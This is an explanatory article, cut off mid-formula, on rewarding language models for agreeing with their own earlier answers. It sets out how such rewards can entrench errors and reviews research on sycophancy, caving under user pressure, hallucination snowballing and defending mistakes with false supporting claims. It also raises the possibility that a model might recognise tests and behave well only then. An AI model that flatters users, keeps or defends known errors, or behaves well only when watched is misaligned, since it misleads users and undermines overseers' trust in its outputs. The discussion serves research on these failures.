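# Rewarding language models for agreeing with their own earlier answers, and the problem of doubling down

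## What it means to reward a model for agreeing with itself

Consistency training is any training that pushes a language model to give matching or compatible outputs across related questions, repeated samples or turns of a conversation, without using labelled correct answers. An agreement reward is a special case that rewards the model when a later answer matches its own earlier one. Researchers are interested in both because a computer can check whether two answers agree even when no human can tell which is true. But the earlier answer may be wrong, so rewarding agreement might teach the model to defend its mistakes instead of making it more reliable.

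Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply inputs together with the outputs they want, and training makes the model more likely to produce those outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward determines how training changes the model and is not a treat that the model receives.

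Both methods normally judge one output at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that many faults show only when someone compares two outputs. Their main example is sycophancy, the habit of shifting answers towards what the user says or seems to want, regardless of truth. Each sycophantic reply can look sensible alone, and the problem appears only when two users with opposite opinions compare their replies. They therefore propose scoring groups of outputs by how well the outputs fit together.

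### Supervision without an answer key

Ordinary training relies on people who know the answer or can at least recognise a good one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where this fails. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picked the one they thought was the man's. Their labels were perfectly consistent but right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model using labels it had produced itself was right 80% of the time.

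*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to find errors in the answers of models that humans cannot grade, without knowing the correct answers. A human verifies that several questions are related in a way that logically constrains their true answers. If the model's answers violate that constraint, at least one of them is wrong. For example, suppose that in 2023 a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts was wrong. Establishing this takes no knowledge of football, but it doesn't show which forecast to reject.

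Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far beyond human level. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%), it changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Each of these changes shows that the engine made an error, even though no human is qualified to judge its individual evaluations.

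Although contradictory answers reveal an error, consistent answers don't show that a model is accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gives an event and its negation probabilities that sum to one, treats paraphrases alike and obeys Bayes' rule, without knowing anything about the events. Fluri and colleagues warn against placing absolute trust in a future model because it passes simple checks. They also found that doing better on one check need not help with another. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of serious inconsistencies between a forecast and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

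This matters more once the check becomes a training signal, because training pushes a model towards the easiest way to satisfy the signal. Burns and colleagues met this problem in 2022 with Contrast-Consistent Search. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training a small probe on a model's internal activity to score the two opposite answers to a question in opposite directions. A second term favours confident scores, which discourages the probe from scoring both answers at the midpoint.

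Wen and colleagues have the model label a whole dataset instead. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. Giving every item the same label would satisfy that criterion, so they add simple logical rules, for instance that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be true. The model then trains on these labels in place of verified answers. On a benchmark of common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, it performed as well as a model trained on correct labels.

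Those benchmarks may have made the method look more reliable than it is. Canavan and colleagues built datasets closer to the intended use, including some where a feature such as political leaning stands out more to the model than truth does. None of the techniques they tried performed reliably on these datasets. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, acknowledge that developers like these methods because they scale and need few or no labels, but stress that consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

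### The case of 221

Suppose someone asks a model whether 221 is prime, and the model says yes. The person then asks what 13 × 17 is, and the model correctly answers 221. The person asks again whether 221 is prime.

The example is invented, but *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar real case. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and offered 13 × 745 as proof, but that product is 9685. The paper calls this hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes a second false claim to support an earlier one, though it can recognise the second claim as false when asked about it separately.

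The model's first two answers about 221 contradict each other, since a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong. The model can become consistent by dropping the claim that 221 is prime, which leaves only true answers. It can also keep that claim and say that 13 × 17 is 231, which is consistent but false. A check for contradictions gives both repairs the maximum score. A reader prefers the first only because the reader can multiply 13 by 17 and check the answer without relying on the model. On the tasks that make consistency training attractive, nobody has an independent way to check the answers.

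The measurement also depends on whether the questions share a conversation. If each one opens a fresh conversation, comparing the answers measures cross-question consistency, the agreement between answers to logically related questions. The model's input then contains none of its earlier answers, so it cannot double down on them. If all three questions come in one conversation, the comparison measures multi-turn consistency, and the model's input for each new answer includes the earlier ones.

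In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used consistency across turns as a reward to keep language models in character as patients, students and chat partners. For one of their scores, a second model compares each reply with every earlier reply, without human labels. A reply gets 1 if it contradicts none of them and 0 if it contradicts any, and the conversation's score is the average from the second reply on. This is sensible for a fictional patient, because the only facts about the patient come from the persona's written description and the patient's earlier replies, such as a mention of a brother.

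Arithmetic is different, and the 221 conversation shows how the same score would behave there, assuming a judge that notices the clash:

- The reply "13 × 17 = 221" contradicts the first answer and scores 0.
- The third reply then scores 0 whatever it is, because "yes" clashes with the product and "no" clashes with the first answer.
- Had the model said that 13 × 17 is 231 and then repeated that 221 is prime, both replies would have scored 1.

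Getting the first question right also leads to a perfect score, which is presumably how a developer hopes the model will get one. But if the first answer is wrong, the model scores zero for correcting it and gets a perfect score for giving a false product that follows from it. Abdulhai and colleagues did not propose their score for questions of fact, so this is not a criticism of their work. But it shows that the effect of rewarding consistency depends heavily on whether anything outside the conversation makes the answers true or false.

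An earlier answer can also be part of the conversation without being visible to the model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models a two-option question and then asked for a final choice, either leaving the first answer in the transcript or replacing it with "xx". This shows whether a model repeats an answer because it would give that answer anyway or because it can see it. They found that seeing the answer often led models to repeat it, and linked this to what psychologists call choice-supportive bias, which here means becoming more confident in an answer merely because one has already chosen it.

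The training method in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) combines everything the user has said over several turns into a single message, then scores a reply by how probable it is under the original model given that message. This rewards the reply for agreeing with how the model would respond if it received all the information at once, outside the conversation. A second reward checks whether the outcome is correct. The method aims to reduce the influence of earlier turns, so two rewards for "agreeing with itself" can have opposite effects on a model.

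### Four outcomes

When a model answers a yes-or-no question twice, there are four possible pairs of answers. The table compares an agreement reward with a grounded reward, which depends only on whether the second answer is true.

| First answer | Later answer | Outcome | Agreement reward | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps a right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Caves | 0 | 0 |
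| Wrong | Right | Corrects | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Doubles down | 1 | 0 |

Both rewards give credit for keeping a right answer and none for abandoning it. They differ when the first answer is wrong. The agreement reward gives the same credit for doubling down as for keeping a right answer, and it gives none for a correction.

The table leaves out conditions on two of its terms. Caving means dropping a right answer under pressure that gives no good reason to drop it, such as a bare "are you sure?". Doubling down means keeping or defending a wrong answer when the model has, or is given, good reason to drop it. A model that repeats a wrong answer without such a reason is still wrong, but it isn't doubling down. In the 221 conversation, the reason is the product that the model has just worked out.

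Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked several small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee reports a cave rate, the share of right first answers that the model abandons, and a correction rate, the share of wrong first answers that it fixes. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, first answered 66.0% of 1,000 questions correctly. When given room for a full reply, it had a cave rate of 13.6% and a correction rate of 43.2%.

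When the rates are multiplied out, the model was right both times on 57.0% of the questions, went from right to wrong on 9.0%, went from wrong to right on 14.7% and was wrong both times on 19.3%, so its final accuracy was 71.7%. If each repeated answer earned an agreement reward of 1, the model would average at most 0.76, because with four options it could also switch from one wrong answer to another. A version that never changed an answer would average 1 but finish at 66.0% accuracy. The reward therefore ranks the less accurate version higher. This comparison doesn't establish what training on the reward would do, since training can also change the first answers.

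The same conflict arises when the model is carrying out a task. *PAIR* (2026), which studies models that complete tasks over many steps, constructs two kinds of examples in which fitting the conversation conflicts with taking the right next step. In the first, the next step fits smoothly but does nothing for the task, such as looking up the same information twice. In the second, the researchers introduce faults into the history, and the next step is objectively correct even if it contradicts the step just before it. A score based on how well a step fits the conversation would favour the useless step.

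A model can double down without lying. A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a claim that a speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. "Doubling down" describes answers and the reasons available for them, and leaves the question of intent open. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 its own false supporting claims in a new session, it rejected most of them, so it could evidently tell that they were false. This doesn't show that the knowledge played any part in the original reply. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to write continuations that cohere with the text so far, which in this case contained a mistake. A model that says for the second time that 221 is prime may only be staying consistent with its earlier text, and an agreement reward would strengthen that habit even if the model had no dishonest intent.

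There are three views on what developers should do. The first is that they should avoid agreement rewards, because these produce entrenchment, a systematic tendency for later beliefs to shift in favour of the earlier belief whatever the evidence. The second, which Pres and colleagues defend, is that many persistent faults of language models are fundamentally inconsistencies, and that developers should train against them directly, with safeguards against trivial solutions. The third is that developers should reward a model for changing its answer when it has good reason to, rather than for agreeing with itself. This view takes its standard from belief revision, a term for both changing one's beliefs in response to new evidence and the theory of how to do so rationally.

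## The case that agreement rewards teach models to defend mistakes

The argument that developers should avoid agreement rewards is about incentives and doesn't assume that models are stubborn or dishonest. A model that corrects a mistake gives up the agreement reward, so training makes corrections rarer. How much rarer depends on what else the reward contains.

### When changing an answer earns more

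Suppose a model has answered a question, has since seen more evidence, and must now answer again. Its final answer earns 1 if it is true, and a further λ (lambda) if it matches the earlier answer. Write p(old) for the probability that the earlier answer is true, given everything now in the conversation, and p(new) for the probability that the best alternative is true. Keeping the earlier answer earns p(old) + λ on average, and switching earns p(new). Switching therefore earns more only when

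p(new) − p(old) > λ.

With two options, p(old) is 1 − p(new), and the condition becomes

p(new) > (1 + λ)/2.

When λ is 0, the threshold is 0.5, so the model earns most by giving the answer more likely to be true. When λ is 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.65. If the evidence makes the new answer 60% likely, switching earns 0.6 while keeping the old answer earns 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the reward favours an answer that is probably wrong. Once λ reaches 1, switching never earns more than keeping the old answer, however good the evidence.

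The threshold describes the behaviour that training pushes towards, even if the model never does this calculation. The probabilities represent how often each answer would be true in cases that look the same to the model.

As a result, two copies of a model with the same evidence can give different final answers because one of them answered earlier. Suppose the full evidence makes answer B 60% likely. A copy that answers only after seeing all of it says B. The other copy answered A early on, when the evidence still pointed that way, and at λ = 0.3 it gets the highest expected reward by staying with A. This is entrenchment, at least in the answers, though the second copy's internal estimate might still favour B.

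A grounded reward limits the damage. In the example, the model passes up a switch only when the new answer's advantage is 0.3 or less, so the losses come from close calls. In the 221 conversation, the correct product makes it nearly certain that 221 is not prime, so an agreement reward of 0.3 would not prevent the correction. Without the grounded reward, keeping the answer earns λ and switching earns nothing, regardless of how likely each answer is to be correct. The model then maximizes its reward by never switching, even after multiplying 13 by 17. Opponents have most reason to worry about this case, since developers turn to agreement rewards largely because they can't check the answers.

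Pres and colleagues, who favour consistency training, propose an objective of the same form, an ordinary training objective plus λ times a consistency score. They score consistent outputs 0 and inconsistent ones −1, but only the gap between the two affects the threshold. They also propose making consistency a hard constraint, so that training considers only models that satisfy it. If the constraint were agreement with an earlier answer, no evidence could outweigh it. However, they write these objectives for related inputs in general, and don't suggest rewarding a model for repeating itself after new evidence comes in. They leave open the question of when consistency causes "harmful rigidity".

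The argument so far explains why a model would keep a mistake. It would also learn to defend one if the score covers the whole conversation, including the reasons it gives when people ask follow-up questions. A true reason that exposes the mistake lowers the score, while a false reason that supports it, such as the claim that 13 × 17 is 231, does not. Adding human ratings might not help much, since Pres and colleagues themselves warn that people are particularly susceptible to plausible-sounding rationales.

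### Which answer training changes

When two answers disagree, changing either one could make them match. Training changes whichever outputs receive credit for the score.

Take a conversation with a first answer y₁ and a second answer y₂, and call the total reward R. A standard reinforcement learning update moves the model's parameters in the direction given by the average of

R × [∇ log p(y₁ | question) + ∇ log p(y₂ | question, y₁)].

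Each ∇ log p term is the direction that makes its answer more likely. If y₁ comes from a stored conversation, it is part of the model's input, and its term disappears. Training can then raise agreement only by changing the second answer, which must also be wrong to match a wrong stored answer. If the model wrote both answers during training and both receive credit, both terms remain, and the first answer can improve too.

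The choice of which answer to hold fixed can decide whether a consistency score makes a model safer or merely more accurate about its own faults. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their behaviour match their descriptions of it. One model stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. The model learns to state a looser rule if training holds the behaviour fixed, or to refuse such requests if training holds the rule fixed. Both changes raise the consistency score. The model produces the rule and the behaviour in separate contexts, so neither is an earlier answer in a conversation, but the same question of which one to change still arises.

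The problem also arises with grounded rewards. *Self-CTRL* compares two outputs with each other, whereas *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes rewards for a model that writes a program and then revises it. When the reward was the improvement from the first program to the second, training often made the first program worse, which left more room to improve. When the reward depended only on the second program, the two programs became tightly coupled and the model did not learn to correct itself.

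### A reward that penalises corrections

The consistency scores of Abdulhai and colleagues show what the incentive looks like in a reward that somebody has actually written down. They define three, all of which rely on a second language model as judge:

- Prompt-to-line consistency compares each reply with the written description of the character.
- Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with the character's earlier replies.
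- Q&A consistency puts multiple-choice questions about the character to the model during the conversation and checks its answers against the description.

Line-to-line consistency, the score applied earlier to the 221 conversation, is the one that resembles an agreement reward. For a conversation with replies r₁ to r_T, it is

1/(T − 1) × the sum, from t = 2 to T, of min J(rᵢ, r_t) over all i < t.

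J is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on a pair of replies. The minimum scores each reply by its lowest agreement with any earlier reply.

Suppose a character makes a factual error in its first reply, and every later reply touches on the same fact unless otherwise noted in the table. The table shows the score of each reply and of the whole conversation.

| What happens after the error | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Score |
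|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never corrects it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |
| Corrects it at turn 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Corrects it at turn 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Corrects it at turn 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/4 |
| Corrects it at turn 3, then avoids the subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

A model that corrects itself at turn 3 loses three quarters of the score, because its true replies at turns 4 and 5 still clash with the error at turn 1. The sooner it corrects itself, the more it loses. It can't recover the loss by going back to the error, as the 221 conversation showed, so it does best to avoid the subject after a correction. Much of this comes from using the minimum. A score that compared each reply only with the one before it would penalise the correction once and give the conversation corrected at turn 3 a score of 3/4.

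A model may be penalized even when it explicitly retracts an earlier statement. The judge is told to check whether a line has a "CLEAR conflict or inconsistency" with any earlier line by the same speaker, with no exception for a speaker who admits a mistake. The judge sees the whole conversation, including anything the other speaker said to prompt the change, but isn't told to consider whether the change was justified. Abdulhai and colleagues don't report a separate test of retractions, so this is an inference from the judge's instructions. The judge already agreed with human raters on line-to-line consistency in 90% to 94% of cases, and a more accurate one wouldn't solve the problem because it would flag more corrections as inconsistencies.

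This resistance to change is largely intended when models simulate people. Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to stop simulated patients with depression from becoming cheerful after a few turns of therapy, and simulated students from dropping their assigned learning style for one that is easier to teach. They acknowledge that their approach "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". They note that real people change their minds, and they hope to allow for this in future work.

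They proposed that any of the three scores could serve as a reward, but they trained the models they report on with prompt-to-line consistency, so their results don't test the line-to-line score as a reward. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The average prompt-to-line score rose from 0.619 to 0.981 in open-ended conversation, from 0.824 to 0.994 for students and from 0.657 to 0.904 for patients. They summarise this as a cut in inconsistency of over 55%. The share of lines that the judge found inconsistent fell by more, for instance from 34.3% to 9.6% for patients.

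Prompt-to-line consistency has almost the opposite effect on corrections. The written description determines what is true of a fictional character, so the score works much like a grounded reward. A character that contradicts its description in two replies and then follows it in the next three scores 3/5, while one that never returns to it scores 0/5. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can make a model stick to a reference text, but they don't show what a reward for agreeing with its own earlier replies would have done.

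The untrained models' results do offer a hint. As conversations grew longer, two of the models departed further from their descriptions, yet their line-to-line scores rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that inconsistent lines generally agree with one another. One of their sample conversations fits this well. The model was playing Ethan, described as having grown up in a small Wisconsin town and working on sustainability at a brewery. In its first reply, the model wrote that Ethan came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. In its second, it had him climbing down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. The judge flagged both replies for contradicting the description and passed three more about Ethan's non-profit work. A line-to-line judge doesn't see the description, so it would have had little basis for flagging any of the five.

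### Who has made the argument

*PAIR* comes close to stating this worry directly. It tests probes that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a step in a task is correct. One test compared wrong steps that continued an earlier error with correct steps that repaired it. Three probes read the model's hidden states, the numerical representations it computes as it processes text, and all three performed at or below chance at ranking the repairs higher. The paper concludes that such a probe, used as a reward, would "actively penalize repair and reward error-perpetuating behavior". A probe of the model's attention patterns, which show what parts of the earlier text it draws on, performed well above chance.

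That conclusion is a prediction based on how the probes ranked the steps. It also concerns rewards read from a model's internal activity, whereas an agreement reward compares the model's answers. Both kinds of reward, however, favour whatever fits the history.

Africa and Mani argue more generally that a consistency method may reinforce a bad behaviour if the behaviour stays stable across the variations that the method compares, and may suppress it if the behaviour is brittle. In their experiments, sycophancy tended to increase and some other faults tended to decrease. A confident mistake that a model repeats however the question is asked would presumably count as stable. However, Africa and Mani don't study models defending earlier answers in a conversation.

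Some evidence also links self-agreement to mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then try to solve it. In a separate medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed errors, even after allowing for their benchmark scores. This is a correlation across only ten models, none of which the researchers trained for consistency, so it can't show that consistency causes the mistakes, but it is evidence against treating self-agreement as a sign of reliability.

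None of these works sets out the whole argument against agreement rewards in conversation. This section reconstructs it from their separate observations, adding the switching threshold, the scores for the five-turn conversation and the step from keeping a mistake to defending it.

### Would models answer more carefully at the start?

One objection is that people think harder about an answer when they know they will be held to it. Even if a model expects nothing, training can favour first answers that hold up when reconsidered, provided the first answer receives credit for later agreement.

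The reply is strong when there is a grounded reward on the final answer, because the agreement reward then gives the model a reason to get its first answer right. If λ is 0.3, a right first answer that the model keeps earns 1.3, a wrong one that it corrects earns 1, and a wrong one that it keeps earns 0.3. Without the agreement reward, the first two would both earn 1, so the model would gain nothing from being right the first time.

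Without a grounded reward, rewarding agreement favours right first answers only while the model still corrects its wrong ones, and training tends to remove those corrections. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its right first answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, because the wrong ones tend to run into contradictions later. With a reward of 1 for each kept answer, right first answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so training favours being right. But the same training also teaches the model to keep its wrong answers, and as that 40% climbs towards 90%, the advantage of a right first answer shrinks to nothing. This argument doesn't establish whether the model would learn to get its first answers right faster than it would learn to keep its wrong ones.

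A model can also agree with its earlier answers by claiming very little. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues concede that consistency training may settle on overly conservative answers that avoid contradiction trivially, so they want to combine it with rewards for being helpful and specific. Even a careful first answer may need to change when new evidence arrives, just as a doctor may need to revise a sensible diagnosis after a blood test.

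Experiments on self-correction support part of the reply. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave models two attempts at each maths problem without telling them whether the first was right. They used standard reinforcement learning to reward correct second attempts, with no reward for agreement. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model quickly learned to leave most answers unchanged.

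Kumar and colleagues attribute this to two strategies that do equally well on the training problems. A model can learn to improve its answer on the second attempt, or it can learn to give its best answer first and keep it. An agreement reward would give the second strategy an advantage, because a correct first answer that the model keeps would earn 1 + λ, while a correct answer reached only on the second attempt would still earn 1. If models drift towards never revising when rewarded only for correctness, an added reward for agreement would presumably push them further that way.

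A model that never revises its answers can still be more accurate than it was before training, though. The untrained model in these experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 52.6% of the problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, because it changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of problems and wrong answers to right ones on only 4.6%. After supervised fine-tuning on examples that included pairs of right answers, it scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Holding firm was a clear gain for a model that revised this badly, but whether it remains one depends on how many answers the model would otherwise correct and how many it would spoil. Accuracy was higher still when Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for turning wrong answers into right ones, along with other changes to the training. That model reached 60.0% on its first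 attempt and 64.4% on its second.

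## The case for training models to be consistent

Supporters of consistency training see an untrained model's tendency to change right answers to wrong ones as part of a wider problem, which is that a model's answers vary with things that don't affect the truth, such as the wording of a question. Pres and colleagues want to fix this by scoring answers in groups. They don't expect more training text to help much, because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain and the problem is still common.

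### Scoring a set of answers

Their remedy starts with a consistency function, φ (phi), which takes a group of related inputs together with the model's outputs and returns one score for the whole group. A developer defines φ by choosing two relations: R, which must hold between the inputs for the check to apply, and S, which must then hold between the outputs. The score is −1 if R holds and S doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

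L(θ) + λ × the average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ).

The xs are the inputs, the ys are outputs sampled from the model, and L is the ordinary training objective. Pres and colleagues want L to use verified answers or rewards so that the model can't satisfy φ trivially. They also allow L to be a penalty for drifting from a reference model. This penalty doesn't require verified answers, but it only keeps the model close to where it started, so it can preserve the model's original mistakes.

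For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and S holds when the two answers mean the same. Suppose one person writes "I'm fairly sure 221 is prime, is it?" and another writes "I doubt that 221 is prime, is it?" A model that agrees with both people scores −1. It scores 0 if it tells both that 221 is not prime, but also if it tells both that 221 is prime. So φ can remove the influence of the user's opinion, but accuracy has to come from L. This isn't a reward for agreeing with an earlier answer, because neither answer comes before the other.

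Pres and colleagues' factual-consistency case is even less like an agreement reward, because it requires the model to change its answers. After a developer teaches a model a new fact, the model should reject every statement that contradicts it, including statements the model used to accept. They count any leftover old answer, which they call a stale belief, as an inconsistency, so a model that repeated its answers from before the update would fail.

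Their formula for this case is too strict because it requires one verdict of "true" and one of "false" whenever two statements contradict each other. "13 × 17 = 231" and "13 × 17 = 241" contradict each other, but both are false, so a model that correctly rejected both would score −1. The formula should penalize a model only for accepting both.

They anticipate the objection that φ merely moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to choose the relations and collect the related inputs. They reply that judging whether two answers fit together is much easier than producing answers that do, and that existing models can do the judging. This is plausible once a developer has chosen the right relation, but a relation that looks sensible can be the wrong one, as with the line-to-line score, which can penalise an honest retraction.

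Pres and colleagues want developers to target particular inconsistencies rather than seek perfect consistency. They acknowledge that consistency training made sycophancy worse in some of Africa and Mani's experiments. They also raise the possibility that a model under pressure to behave consistently everywhere might form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. But people could audit a model that reliably described its own behaviour, and Pres and colleagues think this could be worth some loss of accuracy.

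### How easily models give way

The practical reason to train models to be consistent is that assistants abandon right answers when someone merely objects. In the FlipFlop experiment (Laban and colleagues, 2023), challenging a model's answer made the model less accurate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that and similar studies abandoned 10% to 80% of their right answers, depending on the model and the wording.

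Their own measurements, from October 2026, cover 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have only learned to predict text. The others have had some or all of the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. When the user replied to a right answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept it, and every post-trained version dropped it more often than its base did. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of even the fifth they held most firmly.

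Naming a wrong option had a larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, and for most models, confidence in the original answer made little difference. These tests read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the models reason first. How much a model can write in its reply also affects how often it switches.

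Larger and newer models give way too, though they take more persuading. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models into five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each conversation lasted 20 turns and used a new tactic at every turn, without offering evidence for the falsehood. Every model gave way at least once, either by endorsing a falsehood or by withdrawing its judgement. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs, so they showed that models can give way, but not how often they do.

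The way the newer models gave way complicates the case for consistency. Some of them resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on their predecessors, but they conceded abstract points about knowledge, such as that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data. They then applied those points to the Earth's shape and gave up the correct answer, which made their position consistent with what they had conceded a few turns before. Rewarding multi-turn consistency therefore wouldn't obviously have protected the correct answer, though rewarding consistency with everything else the model accepts about geography and astronomy might have.

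Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, proposed both a score for this kind of stability and a way to improve it. They challenged six models from 2024 over eight rounds with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most right first answers, 85%, but its accuracy over the follow-up rounds was 63%, below GPT-4o's 71%. Their position-weighted score for a conversation is

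s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …,

where each s is 1 if the model gives the right answer in that round and 0 if it doesn't, and γ (gamma) lies between 0 and ½. With γ below ½, each round outweighs all the later ones together. At γ = 0.4, a model that is right in the first of four rounds and wrong in the rest scores 1, while a model that slips in the first round and recovers for the other three scores 0.624. Li and colleagues justify the weighting by arguing that early changes can do more harm in fields such as medicine.

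To make GPT-4o steadier, Li and colleagues estimated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities of the words it produced, and wrote that number into the conversation beside the answer. Average accuracy over the eight rounds rose from 71.3% to 74.8% without further training. In principle this could also help with corrections, since a model might reconsider an answer marked with low confidence. But they followed up only the questions that a model had first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answers would get the top score. If they had included wrong first answers and scored each round by whether the answer was correct, the same formula would have given higher scores to models that corrected their mistakes quickly.

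Yao and colleagues give another reason not to treat a low rate of changed answers as a sign of good judgement. They measured each model's lead, meaning the log-probability of its own answer minus that of a wrong option, and how much a user's suggestion reduced it. The model switches to the suggested option only if the suggestion removes the whole lead, so a suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training multiplied the models' typical leads by roughly two to twenty. As a result, when the suggestion came in the same message as the question, assistants switched less often than base models, although the suggestions shifted their log-probabilities at least as much. Yao and colleagues point out that a large lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right ones from bad advice. Training for firmness alone could therefore make a model miss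 useful corrections, like those that left Lee's small model more accurate after a bare challenge.

### Is truth the easiest thing to keep consistent?

In the sycophancy example, φ depended on L for the truth. A more ambitious argument is that consistency alone can lead to the truth if the model has to be consistent across enough questions.

A model that answers that 221 is prime must, to be consistent, also answer that 13 × 17 is not 221. But 13 × 17 is 13 × 10 plus 13 × 7, or 130 + 91, so it must also get one of those products wrong or add them incorrectly. Each new error contradicts other sums that the model would otherwise get right. True answers don't require these further errors, because they all describe the same world. The more questions the model has to answer, the more improbable answers it must give to stay consistent with one mistake.

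The method that Wen and colleagues used to label data without human help puts this idea into practice. They score a complete set of labels by

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. To compute mutual predictability, the pretrained model sees every labelled example except one and assigns a probability to the label of the one left out. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the examples. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model already has, such as being mathematically correct.

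Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives for the clashing pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
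4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, but less and less often as the search goes on.

Unlike an agreement reward, this algorithm does not favor earlier labels over later ones. It can return to any label and replace it. To test this, Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately.

Models trained on the resulting labels reached 77.0% on judging solutions to school mathematics problems and 90.9% on common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models trained on correct labels. On judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning, and then used that reward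 model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model scored this assistant about the same overall as one trained on human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Logical consistency accounts for only part of this success. Contrast-Consistent Search, an older method that looks for opposite verdicts on opposite answers, reached 67.0%, 63.0% and 53.0% on the same three tasks. The comparison isn't clean, because that method works on a model's internal activity. But Wen and colleagues also found that removing the logical rules from their own method often made its best results only slightly worse. The rules mainly kept the method from giving everything the same label, which almost always happened without them on the helpfulness task. Wen and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the mutual predictability term.

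*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of where the supervision comes from. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the set's probability under the pretrained model, taking each answer in turn given the ones before it. The order would make no difference if the model obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but real models obey them only approximately. On this account, the pretrained model already contains the supervision because it learned from text that mostly reflects how the world is, and maximising coherence draws that supervision out.

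They prove a guarantee for the case where a developer has N verified labels and chooses answers that balance fitting those labels against being coherent. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

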